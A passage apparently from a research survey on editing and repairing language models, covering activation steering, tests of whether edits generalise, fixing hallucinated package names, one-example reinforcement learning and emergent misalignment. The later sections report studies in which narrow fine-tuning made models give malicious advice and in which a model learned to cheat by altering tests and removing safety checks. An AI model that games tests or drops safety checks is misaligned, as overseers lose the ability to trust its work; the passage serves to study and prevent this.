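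where $\Sigma$ is now the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary text. Directions that ordinary text uses heavily therefore cost more to disturb. Their method, COAST, keeps the length of the hidden state fixed, requires a chosen amount of alignment with the target direction, and searches for the $x$ that does the least damage.

Suppose the hidden state is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the first number must rise to 0.6. Rotating straight towards the target gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), which shrinks the other two numbers by the same proportion. If the penalty for changing the second number is ten times that for changing the third, these two changes have a total penalty of 0.17. COAST would give approximately (0.6, 0.575, 0.556), with a penalty of 0.066, because it barely changes the sensitive second number and mostly reduces the third.

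On four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, COAST was up to 20% more accurate on general tests than adding a vector, at the same rate of success in producing the target behaviour. It slowed generation by 0.9% to 4.0%. But most of the improvement seems to come from keeping the length fixed, because the straight rotation, Slerp, did almost as well. Averaged over all steering strengths, the two methods differed in accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points on each model, and Slerp was slightly ahead on two of the four.

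Nguyen and colleagues also found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their damage measure and accuracy on each of six tests. This is weaker support for the measure than it seems, because the data cover a range of steering strengths, and stronger steering in any direction raises the measured damage and lowers accuracy. The comparison between COAST and Slerp better tests whether the measure can identify safer directions, and the small difference between them suggests only a slight benefit.

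### Forecasting side effects

A common way to predict what a steering vector will disturb is to measure the cosine similarity between its direction and the direction for a behaviour that should stay the same. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues tested this check on 67 behaviours, including conciseness, thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each behaviour at several strengths, and a language model scored the answers for all 67 behaviours.

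Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a side effect, typically a change of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of this followed one pattern, in which steering made answers either longer and more elaborate or shorter and plainer.

Cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so a low similarity is not good evidence that a steering vector is safe. One reason is that the similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, while the side effects often differ. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. When steering each of two behaviours affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

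Ong and colleagues forecast the effects from ordinary, unsteered answers instead. They fitted a matrix $M$ that predicts a later layer's hidden state from the one at the steering layer, and trained a linear probe $q_j$ to detect each behaviour $j$ in the later layer. The forecast effect of steering along $v$ is

$$q_j\cdot(Mv).$$

The matrix estimates how the push changes by the time it reaches the later layer, and the probe estimates how that change will affect the behaviour. The forecasts needed at most about 2,000 unsteered answers per model, while measuring all the effects directly took about 128,000 steered ones.

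For the 10% of pairs with the largest forecast effects, the method predicted the direction of the behaviour's change correctly 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting the size of the change. Ranking behaviours by how much other steering vectors had already moved them identified the largest effects better, but requires steering experiments. The scores are also uncertain, because blind human ratings reproduced the language model's ordering on only four of 15 prominent behaviours.

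These forecasts are useful for choosing which behaviours to test first, but they are too unreliable to replace the tests. In principle, the formula also applies to the shift that a gradient method such as GradCuit calculates for a single problem. But Ong and colleagues tested it only on fixed vectors added at every token, while GradCuit changes about a dozen hidden states before the answer begins.

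## Whether a repair carries over to related cases

A patch can have few side effects simply because it rarely does anything. GRACE, for example, got nearly all edited facts right but almost none of the reworded questions about them. A repair to the median function should work beyond the request that exposed the bug, and there are easier and harder ways to test this:

| Test | Example | What a pass suggests |
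|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | The original request, with the correct code supplied up to the return line | The model now prefers the right token at this point |
| Paraphrase | A request for the middle value of a sorted list | The repair depends on the meaning of the request |
| Free generation | The model writes the whole function and stops | The repair survives the model's own choices of token |
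| Consequence | A function that flags values far from the median | The model can use the repair as a step in other work |
| Different task, same fault | A quartile function, which may also need to average two values | The repair reached a shared cause |

These levels of generality aren't strictly ordered, since a repaired model may write the whole function correctly for the original request and still fail on a paraphrase. Each test also needs a comparison with the unrepaired model, which may already have been able to write a correct quartile function.

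### Other wordings

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave frontier models 16 examples of a simple task, such as finding a word's antonym or a country's capital. These models then edited Qwen2.5-0.5B without gradients so that it could do the task with no examples in its prompt. All the test prompts had the same layout, with the query after the label "Input" and a space for the answer after "Output".

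In one version of the experiment, GPT-6 Astra was told only about this layout. In another, it could see four layouts and was told that its score would be the average over them. The table compares both versions with LoRA training on the same 16 examples and with the original model given those examples in its prompt. No method had access to the five layouts in the last column, except that the original model's prompt examples always used the same layout as the question.

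| Accuracy (%) | Original layout | Question-and-answer layout | Five other layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited for one layout | 92.6 | 12.8 | 5–7 |
| Edited for four layouts | 83.8 | 84.7 | 20.9 |
| LoRA | 87.9 | 59.6 | 29.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 89.3 | 88.6 | 79.9 |

(The range in the first row covers all the frontier models that edited for one layout.)

The edits carried over to other wordings only when the editor was told it would be scored on them, and even then they worked on few wordings beyond those listed. Gradient training did somewhat better on unfamiliar layouts but still lost about two-thirds of its accuracy.

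The weights show why the narrow edits failed. Many of them add a neuron that detects the prompt's layout through its input weights and supplies the task through its write vector. In 23 working edits of this kind, the strongest neuron had a median activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks in the same layout, and zero on ordinary text. Because the neuron responds mostly to the layout, an antonym edit could fail on a reworded antonym question and still interfere with a question about capitals in the original layout.

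Covering four layouts also took larger edits. The median number of changed weights rose from about 546,000 to 8.7 million, and average perplexity on ordinary text rose to 19.9, from 17.3 in the original model. The prompts were rigid and the model was very small, so the drop may be unusually steep. ASTRA's code patches, for instance, still worked with a prompt style they had not been built from.

### Writing the answer without help

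Most tests of edited facts give the model help that no user could provide. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual test with a more realistic one. The usual test gives the model a bare question and, at each prediction, the correct preceding tokens (teacher forcing). It stops at the length of the correct answer and scores the share of matching tokens. In the realistic test, the prompt also contains instructions, and the model writes its own tokens until it produces a full stop, a line break or an end marker. Another language model then judges the answer.

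The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and MEND trains a separate network to turn gradients into weight updates. Every edit started from the original weights.

| Correct (%) | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.2 | 47.0 |
| MEND | 96.7 | 28.8 | 24.4 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 74.1 | 65.6 |
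| MEMIT | 95.0 | 68.5 | 63.4 |
| WISE | 99.9 | 13.9 | 8.1 |
| GRACE | 98.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

All six methods scored nearly perfectly on the usual test. In the realistic test, ROME and MEMIT did far better than the rest, and rewording the question lowered scores by at most another 9 points. The ranking depends on the model, though, since MEND scored 71.9% on Mistral 7B in the same test.

Supplying the correct tokens hides errors because it stops one mistake from causing others. Suppose an answer has four tokens and the edited model gets only the second one wrong when it is given the correct preceding tokens. It scores 75%. If it has to continue from its own wrong token instead, it may also get the third and fourth wrong, which would lower its score to 25%.

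This can't explain the whole drop, however. If a model always picks its most probable token and gets every token right with help, it will write exactly the same answer without help, as long as the prompt is the same. Teacher forcing therefore inflates the score only for answers that contain at least one error. Yang and colleagues tested the differences separately on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 questions from their own set, QAEdit. Combining their results shows how the score falls as each kind of help disappears:

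| Correct (%) | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Model also writes its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Judge also scores the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Model also decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

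Having the model write its own tokens lowered ROME's score by 8 points, and letting it decide when to stop lowered the score by 23. Without instructions in the prompt, letting the model decide when to stop was even more damaging, and cut FT-M's score from 100% to 20.2%. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one repeated Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over. Another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when the correct answer was just April 1st. An edit that raises the probability of the answer's tokens may not raise the probability of stopping after them.

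The final row is a strict measure of whether the fact was stored, because a person could still use an answer that repeats the right name. But it fairly measures whether the edited model works, especially for code, where extra text can stop a program from running. Repairs like ASTRA's, which researchers check by running tests on freely written code, avoid the problem.

The realistic test also makes accumulated damage look worse. After ROME or MEMIT made 1,000 successive edits to one copy of a model, each of the three models answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. With FT-M, the best method, they answered 22.9% to 53.1% correctly.

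### Using an edited fact in reasoning

An edit is more useful if the model can draw conclusions from it. For example, if an edit changes the birthplace of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia, the model should also change its answer about the famous food of his home city. Earlier studies mostly found that edited models handle such questions badly, often answering with the new fact itself, in this case "Philadelphia".

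Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, argue that these studies tested the wrong thing. An edit specifies the model's output for one fact, and infinitely many models satisfy that requirement while answering the food question differently. Nothing in the edit itself selects the right one. But a capable model can already combine facts, so it may need only the new one:

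$$\text{food}(\text{home}(\text{Hughes}))=\text{food}(\text{Philadelphia})=\text{cheesesteak}.$$

Ye and colleagues call this compositional generalisation. They expect it mainly in conversation, because that is where developers train models to reason. Earlier tests measured the probability of an answer as the direct continuation of a sentence, which allows no intermediate steps.

Ye and colleagues tested four chat models by making one false edit at a time and then asking two-step questions in the normal chat format. A language model scored each reply from 0 to 5 on whether it reasoned from the new fact, and the table shows the average scores rescaled to be out of 100. FT is ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact.

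| Use of the new fact (0–100) | Unedited | FT | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The unedited models scored close to zero, so the edits caused the change. Human ratings of 100 replies agreed closely with the language model's scores. With ROME on Qwen3.5, 56.7% of replies got full marks and 24.2% got zero, so the model usually either used the new fact properly or didn't use it. Among the correct replies, 81.3% worked through the two steps in order.

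These results are good evidence that a model can use an edited fact as a premise, but weaker evidence that stronger reasoning explains this. The scores rise down the table for ROME and MEMIT, but not for FT or MEND. With ROME, the smallest model reached three-quarters of the largest one's score with about one-eighteenth as many parameters.

The low score on one test and the high score on the other are also hard to compare, because the tests measure different abilities. The older test counts a failure whenever the model assigns a higher probability to the new fact than to the correct final answer. With ROME on Qwen3.5, this happened on only 30.2% of two-step questions. The correct answer ranked higher on about 70%, though the model would not necessarily have written it. The new test also changed the prompt format, the scoring and the room for reasoning at once. Asking the same chat models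 to answer immediately would show how much the reasoning contributes.

The main objection to these edits is that they may overfit, teaching the model to give the new answer whenever the subject comes up. The chat experiments answer only part of this objection. After a MEMIT edit, the three larger models assigned the new answer a higher probability than the correct one on 70–75% of questions about *other* facts concerning the same subject, up from 2–6% before the edit. For instance, an edited model might rank "Philadelphia" above "musician" as Hughes's profession. Ye and colleagues did not repeat these questions in the chat format, so we don't know whether that format reduces this error too.

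The published replies suggest that some of it remains. After an edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda*, a Spanish play, to Tamil, Qwen3.5 correctly listed places where Tamil is official but also called the play a Tamil epic poem. After another edit changed a German railway station's location to Switzerland, the model named a Swiss canton for it. Replies like these can get full marks for using the new fact.

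Some overfitting comes from too high a learning rate. MEMIT uses gradient descent to find the hidden state that produces the new answer, and its usual learning rate of 0.5 pushes that state far outside the normal range. On Llama 3.1, Ye and colleagues lowered the rate to 0.01 and raised the step limit from 25 to 100. This brought the hidden states back to normal sizes and reduced overfitting more than MEMIT-LTI, which adds three penalties for that purpose. Someone repairing a model could try this before a more complicated method.

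Chat formats may also explain some of the failures in the realistic test on ZsRE and QAEdit, because chat training teaches a model when to end its reply. In the chat experiments, replies after ROME and MEMIT edits scored between 77 and 91 out of 100 for fluency, which includes avoiding repetition. But the two studies used different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Invented software packages

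Facts are convenient for testing generality, but a program can directly check some behaviours, such as whether a model recommends software packages that exist. Language models sometimes recommend packages with plausible but invented names, and an attacker can publish malicious code under one of these names. When a user asked for Python packages to work with weather-forecasting tools, Llama 3.1 8B listed two real packages and two invented ones, `ecmwfr` and `pyeawr`.

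Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, repair this fault with gradients from an exact verifier. Their method, BOUND, looks up each recommended name in PyPI, the main Python package index. It counts a name as valid if the package had a release before the model's knowledge cutoff. This gives it two sets of tokens for the start of an answer, $G$ for valid names and $H$ for invented ones, and a score for the model's preference between them:

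$$R=\log\sum_{v\in H}e^{\ell_v}-\lambda\log\sum_{v\in G}e^{\ell_v}.$$

BOUND backpropagates $R$ to every attention and feed-forward matrix, multiplies each weight by its gradient, and selects the five matrices whose products have the largest average absolute value. It then trains LoRA updates for those matrices. One part of the loss raises the probability of the valid names, and another limits changes in the model's predictions on related prompts. A third adds $-\log(1-p)$ for every invented name, where $p$ is the probability of that name.

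The last term corrects confident mistakes much better than a simple rejection does. For a one-token name, the term's gradient with respect to the token's logit is the token's probability, $p$. At $p = 0.99$, a step of size 1 lowers the logit by 0.99, compared with 0.01 for a rejection.

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeekCoder, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that had often produced invented names. Each repair used 50 prompts in which the model recommended packages. The later rows show how far it carried over, averaged over the three models:

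| Invented share of package names (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts used in the repair | 44.6 | 9.0 |
| New prompts, same task | 44.2 | 15.3 |
| Writing installation commands | 33.4 | 22.0 |
| Writing complete programs | 26.2 | 22.8 |

The relative reduction falls from 80% on the original prompts to 65% on new ones, 34% for installation commands and 13% for complete programs. The repair therefore affected something the tasks share, but it didn't remove one cause behind all the errors. The 13% figure may understate the transfer. Programs import modules, whose names can differ from package names, and Liu and colleagues used the unrepaired model to translate between the two, which could have added invented names.

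The choice of matrices mattered here. On a sample of 100 new prompts, the invented share was 15.1% with the selected matrices and 21.5% with the same number of randomly chosen ones.

A model can also avoid invented names by recommending nothing. After ROME edits, 16% of Llama's answers to the original prompts contained an invented package, down from 83%, but only 1.1% contained a real one. For installation commands, the same model named no packages, real or invented, after full fine-tuning. BOUND avoided this problem, and on new prompts it raised the share of answers with at least one real package from 80.5% to 82.3%.

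Even this measure doesn't show whether a valid package suits the task. A model that recommended the same popular package for every request would have a perfect score. BOUND also trains on the real packages from the model's earlier answers without checking that they were appropriate, so it could reinforce poor recommendations. Testing whether the recommended packages solve the user's problem would show whether the repair improved the advice or only made the packages safer to install.

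### Gains that shrink on new data

A repair can also look general because its developer kept adjusting it on the same test items. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 edit a small Qwen model that reads images and text. Claude used no gradients, but it repeatedly changed the weights and measured the result on development items. The score was accuracy for maths and one minus the character error rate for the reading tasks.

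| Gain in score | Development items | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic documents | 0.114 | almost 0 |
| English documents | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Visual maths | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| English handwriting | 0.016 | 0.013 |

Hennara and colleagues also report a held-out gain of 0.049 (standard error 0.020) for the longer of the two runs on Arabic documents, so this edit may have had a small real effect.

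Choosing the best of several noisy results is enough to produce a gap this large. On the document tasks, the agent often compared models on only eight items at a time, which gave standard errors between 0.03 and 0.13. Suppose it tries 12 useless edits and measures each with an independent standard error of 0.07. The best of them will appear to gain about

$$1.63\times 0.07\approx 0.114$$

on average, where 1.63 is the expected maximum of 12 standard normal variables. The effect applies equally to gradient methods if someone uses the same tests to choose a learning rate, a layer or a stopping point.

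Teacher forcing also misled the agent. One edit for Arabic handwriting raised the probabilities of the correct tokens when the program supplied the preceding text, but lowered the score by 0.012 when the model generated the text itself.

A gain that holds on new items may still not extend to other kinds of text. The English handwriting edit kept most of its gain on new items because they came from the same collection, where the reference texts put a space before punctuation marks, and the edit made the model add these spaces too. The word error rate on a private test set fell by about 40%, but the character error rate barely changed. On ordinary text, the extra spaces would be errors.

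The maths edits show the same problem more clearly. About two-thirds of the original model's replies hit a 256-token limit, so the agent made the replies shorter. This helped on held-out questions from the development set's source, but on a different set of visual maths questions accuracy fell from 24.8% to 19.9% in one run and 17.1% in the other. Testing only on new questions from the original source would not have revealed this drop. Like the edits that stopped a model's reasoning loops, these edits helped the model finish its answers, but the shorter answers left out reasoning that harder questions needed.

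### A robot edit that helped other tasks

A repair sometimes carries over to more cases than intended. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) studied a simulated robot that dropped the cube too early when told to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl. A clearer instruction usually avoided the mistake. They measured how the clearer wording changed the model's internal activations, then used a formula, without gradients, to make the original wording produce similar changes. Successes rose from 27 to 106 out of 128 attempts.

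Without further changes, the same edit raised successes out of 64 attempts from 22 to 44 at picking up eyeglasses, and from 8 to 36 at putting a cube to the left of a bowl. None of the other 13 tasks changed significantly, and the robot still never put the cube to the right of the bowl. Abbas and Seraj had not predicted which tasks would improve, so the transfer doesn't confirm a particular explanation of the fault. The edit helped other tasks when they placed it in the part of the model that reads the instruction, but a similar correction in the parts that control movement did not.

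## Narrow corrections that change behaviour broadly

The robot edit helped two tasks it wasn't meant to improve. The effects of training on a few narrow cases can spread much further, and they can be helpful or harmful. The clearest examples come from training runs that make tens to thousands of updates and change weights far more freely than a patch does, so they don't directly measure the risk from a small repair. But harmful effects also spread when training can change a weight matrix in only one direction, which is close to what a patch does.

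### Training on one maths problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, copied 128 times to fill a training batch. At every step the model answered each copy eight times. A program gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched the recorded solution, and GRPO updated the weights. Training on one geometry problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave the same accuracy.

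They chose candidates by how much the model's success on each problem had varied during an earlier run on all 1,209, so they used the full set to find the one example. But most of the problems they tested gave large gains. Of 14 problems tested alone, 12 raised accuracy by at least 28 points. The other two, whose recorded answers the model almost never produced, raised it by 18 and 9 points.

Another of the successful problems is to find the speed of the wind on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the recorded answer is 12.8. Before any training, the model could already do nearly everything the problem required, answering 12.7 in 57.8% of samples and 12.8 in 6.3%.

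Accuracy on the wind problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but average accuracy on six maths tests rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With the geometry problem, the test average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's reasoning about the wind problem mixed correct calculation with multilingual nonsense, but its solutions to the test problems stayed readable and 74% were right.

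If all eight answers to a copy pass, GRPO's reward gradient is zero, so something else must explain the later gains. The training also included an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens. Without the bonus, accuracy improved little after step 150. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that the bonus makes the model try new approaches, while the reward keeps those approaches correct on the one problem being checked.

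### Gains in other subjects

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on one maths problem for 140 steps and tested it on other subjects. They compared this with training on the full MATH dataset of about 8,000 problems and on LIMR, a selection of 1,389 of them. The last column averages eight subject groups, including five not shown.

| Accuracy (%) | Maths | Physics | Biology | Average |
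|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| One solved prealgebra problem in the prompt | 22.3 | 11.2 | 40.3 | 19.4 |
| Trained on MATH | 37.2 | 12.8 | 31.4 | 19.5 |
| Trained on LIMR | 38.0 | 11.6 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| Trained on one prealgebra problem | 38.0 | 17.4 | 51.7 | 29.2 |
| Trained on one geometry problem | 15.5 | 9.9 | 55.1 | 23.8 |

The prealgebra problem did better on average than either dataset. The geometry problem helped most in biology but made the model worse at maths.

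Li, Huang and colleagues also had language models write problems that combine several sciences, and report that the best one worked better than any natural problem. The task in that problem is to calculate how many photons would break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The recorded answer is 2, but two photons supply only 598.5 of the 600 kilojoules per mole required, so strictly the answer should be 3. The slightly wrong answer did not prevent the gain, as with the wind problem.

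### New skill or better formatting

The original model scored 5.1% in biology, which is lower than the 10% or so expected from guessing, as many of the questions offer about ten choices. The model was probably failing to give an answer that the scoring program could read. Adding one solved prealgebra problem to the prompt raised the score to 40.3% without any training, which is about three-quarters of the gain from training on a problem of the same kind. The problem contains no biology, so the model must already have known most of what it needed.

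Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the same explanation by changing what they rewarded on the wind problem:

| Training signal | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 36.0 |
| Recorded answer, 12.8 | 74.8 |
| More accurate answer, 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Wrong answer that the model can learn to give, 4 | 57.0 |
| Wrong answer that the model never gives | 64.4 |
| Entropy bonus only, with no reward | 63.4 |
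| Any answer in the required format | 65.4 |

The model earns no reward for an answer it never gives, so only the entropy bonus has much effect, and the two scores are nearly the same. A wrong answer that the model can learn does more harm because training reinforces bad reasoning.

The format-reward result comes from a separate comparison, in which rewarding the recorded answer gave 72.8%. On MATH-500, rewarding the format alone produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained, or 80%. Averaged over all six maths tests, it produced two-thirds of the gain. About 40% of the original model's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition, which could stop the model from reaching a final answer, much like the reasoning loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

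Models without this problem gained much less. An already instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B went from 73.4% to 74.6%, and Llama 3.2 3B went from 40.8% to 45.8%. Putting the wind problem and a solution in the prompt raised the 7B Qwen maths model's accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training on the problem.

Formatting doesn't account for the whole gain, since rewarding the correct answer still beat rewarding the format by 7.4 points. The rest could come from a new skill or more reliable use of an old one. *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a re-analysis, favours the second explanation. It applied one-example training to logic puzzles and found that models improved on the same type of puzzle, but that the gain transferred poorly to other types.

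Studies of the models' internals mostly agree with this, though their models were trained on more than one example. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), about 86% of the growth in internal features occurred in the first 50 steps, when formatting was improving. Another 2,000 steps brought a modest gain in reasoning, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a lenient scoring rule. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints on grade-school arithmetic. The model's internal representations of reasoning errors stayed the same, and the only detectable change was concentrated at the final answer.

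The main evidence that longer training may build new abilities comes from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which found 13 reasoning features that were inactive early in training and became active later. For a repair, though, it is safer to expect that one verified example can make a model use an ability more often but won't supply one it lacks. *ReSI-Math* (2026) mentions a similar result for distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model's output. A single question recovered much of the gain from a full dataset.

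### Bad code and bad conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. This spread from a narrow fault to generally harmful behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

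In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They also trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of wrong advice led to broad misalignment, but the matching correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

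The effect also appeared when the researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A numerical reward contains much less information about how to misbehave than thousands of written examples do, so they take the result as a sign that the model already had a representation of bad behaviour that training could strengthen.

### The toxic persona feature

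To find that representation, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features from a set of 2.1 million. They measured which features became more active after the model was trained on bad advice, then added or subtracted the directions of the top 1,000 to see which ones changed the model's behaviour.

The strongest feature, called the toxic persona, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Several other influential features concern sarcasm and deliberately bad advice.

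The feature could also give an early warning. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Reward hacking produced a subtler change. One version of o3-mini learned to cheat on coding tasks because its grader didn't detect changes to the tests, and by the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time. Another version, trained with a stricter grader, almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the cheating version more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that conflicted with its goal. It did not invent more facts about events after its knowledge cutoff.

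### Reversing the effect

Further training can reverse emergent misalignment quickly. The misalignment score of the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code fell to 0.1% after 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, and to 0.5% after the same number of steps on correct health advice. However, the health advice mostly suppressed the spread of misalignment beyond code, and the model retrained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

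Such quick recoveries can be partly an artefact of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist further misalignment, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further risky advice could misalign the model again. The study used a different model and data from OpenAI's, so it doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but a similar check on length would make that result more convincing.

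### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose a mechanism that starts in pretraining, where a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters. Later training on bad answers strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because doing so makes those answers more probable and lowers the loss. That character also behaves badly in other contexts, so the model's behaviour changes wherever the character is active.

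A small calculation illustrates why a gradient might favour this route. Suppose that raising a general "bad character" feature by $a$ and a specific "insecure code" feature by $b$ increases the logit of an insecure line by

$$3a+b.$$

The gradient is (3, 1), so one step of size 1 raises the general feature by 3 and the specific one by 1. The logit rises by 10, and nine of those ten points come from the general feature. A narrow solution that changes only the specific feature could produce the same rise, but $b$ would have to increase by 10, which is about three times the length of the combined change, $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\approx 3.2$.

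The one-example maths results fit the same pattern. Training on the wind problem rewards a general habit of working through a problem and finishing with a readable answer, and this habit helps on nearly every other problem too.

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), by Soligo and colleagues, supports this account. It found that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than the narrow one, according to Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) in *Follow the Gradient*. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule. None of their schedules gave clearly better behaviour at the same or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, the better a model learned the bad advice, the more broadly misaligned it became.

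Different fine-tunes may also use the same parts of a model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, by their connection to misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in every fine-tune.

### Evidence against a single general feature

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on the training data rather than on a general evil character. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance between its hidden state in the original model and the average hidden state for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the trained model's reply tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing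 its content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

The distance result is weaker evidence against a general feature than it may seem. A weight change affects each input according to how much it overlaps with the training inputs, as with the patch for the median function. An update that strengthens one general feature would therefore also have its largest effect on prompts close to the training data.

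A second result is harder to explain with a single feature. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those learned from medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

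OpenAI's results are also consistent with several features contributing to the misbehaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did reduce its accuracy. Models trained on different bad data also misbehaved in different ways.

Reddy and colleagues tested the gradients directly. As with confidence and correctness in LTPO, a small step that makes one output more probable also makes another more probable only if their gradients point in broadly similar directions. If the proposed mechanism operates from the start of training, the gradients of insecure code should point towards harmful replies even in the original model. The researchers compared 6,000 insecure programs with 6,000 similar secure ones, measuring how well each program's gradient matched those of harmful replies from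 a misaligned model. In the original models, a random insecure program matched better than a random secure one 55% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Mistral, close to the 50% expected by chance. After training on insecure code, the figures were 60% for Qwen and 87% for Mistral.

The link therefore seems to form mostly during training, although the comparison may have missed an earlier link because it used compressed gradients from only the last four layers. The result is evidence against the simplest version of the mechanism, in which the first gradient already points towards a general bad character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as contested, and notes that measured misalignment can change substantially with a different judge or threshold.

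### Keeping training narrow

Stopping early is the simplest precaution. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both runs. In the seven runs where the effect appeared, models had learned an average of 93% of the coding behaviour by the last checkpoint before it appeared. One DeepSeek run had reached 93% by step 8 of about 40, while one Qwen run had reached only 75% at its last safe checkpoint.

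A checkpoint counted as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant, but it could still have changed. OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active before the misalignment score rose, so internal features are worth checking as well as replies. The effect may also be rare only with insecure code, since other researchers found strong misalignment in much smaller models trained on bad advice.

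When developers can't inspect checkpoints, they can lower the learning rate. Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the usual value, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

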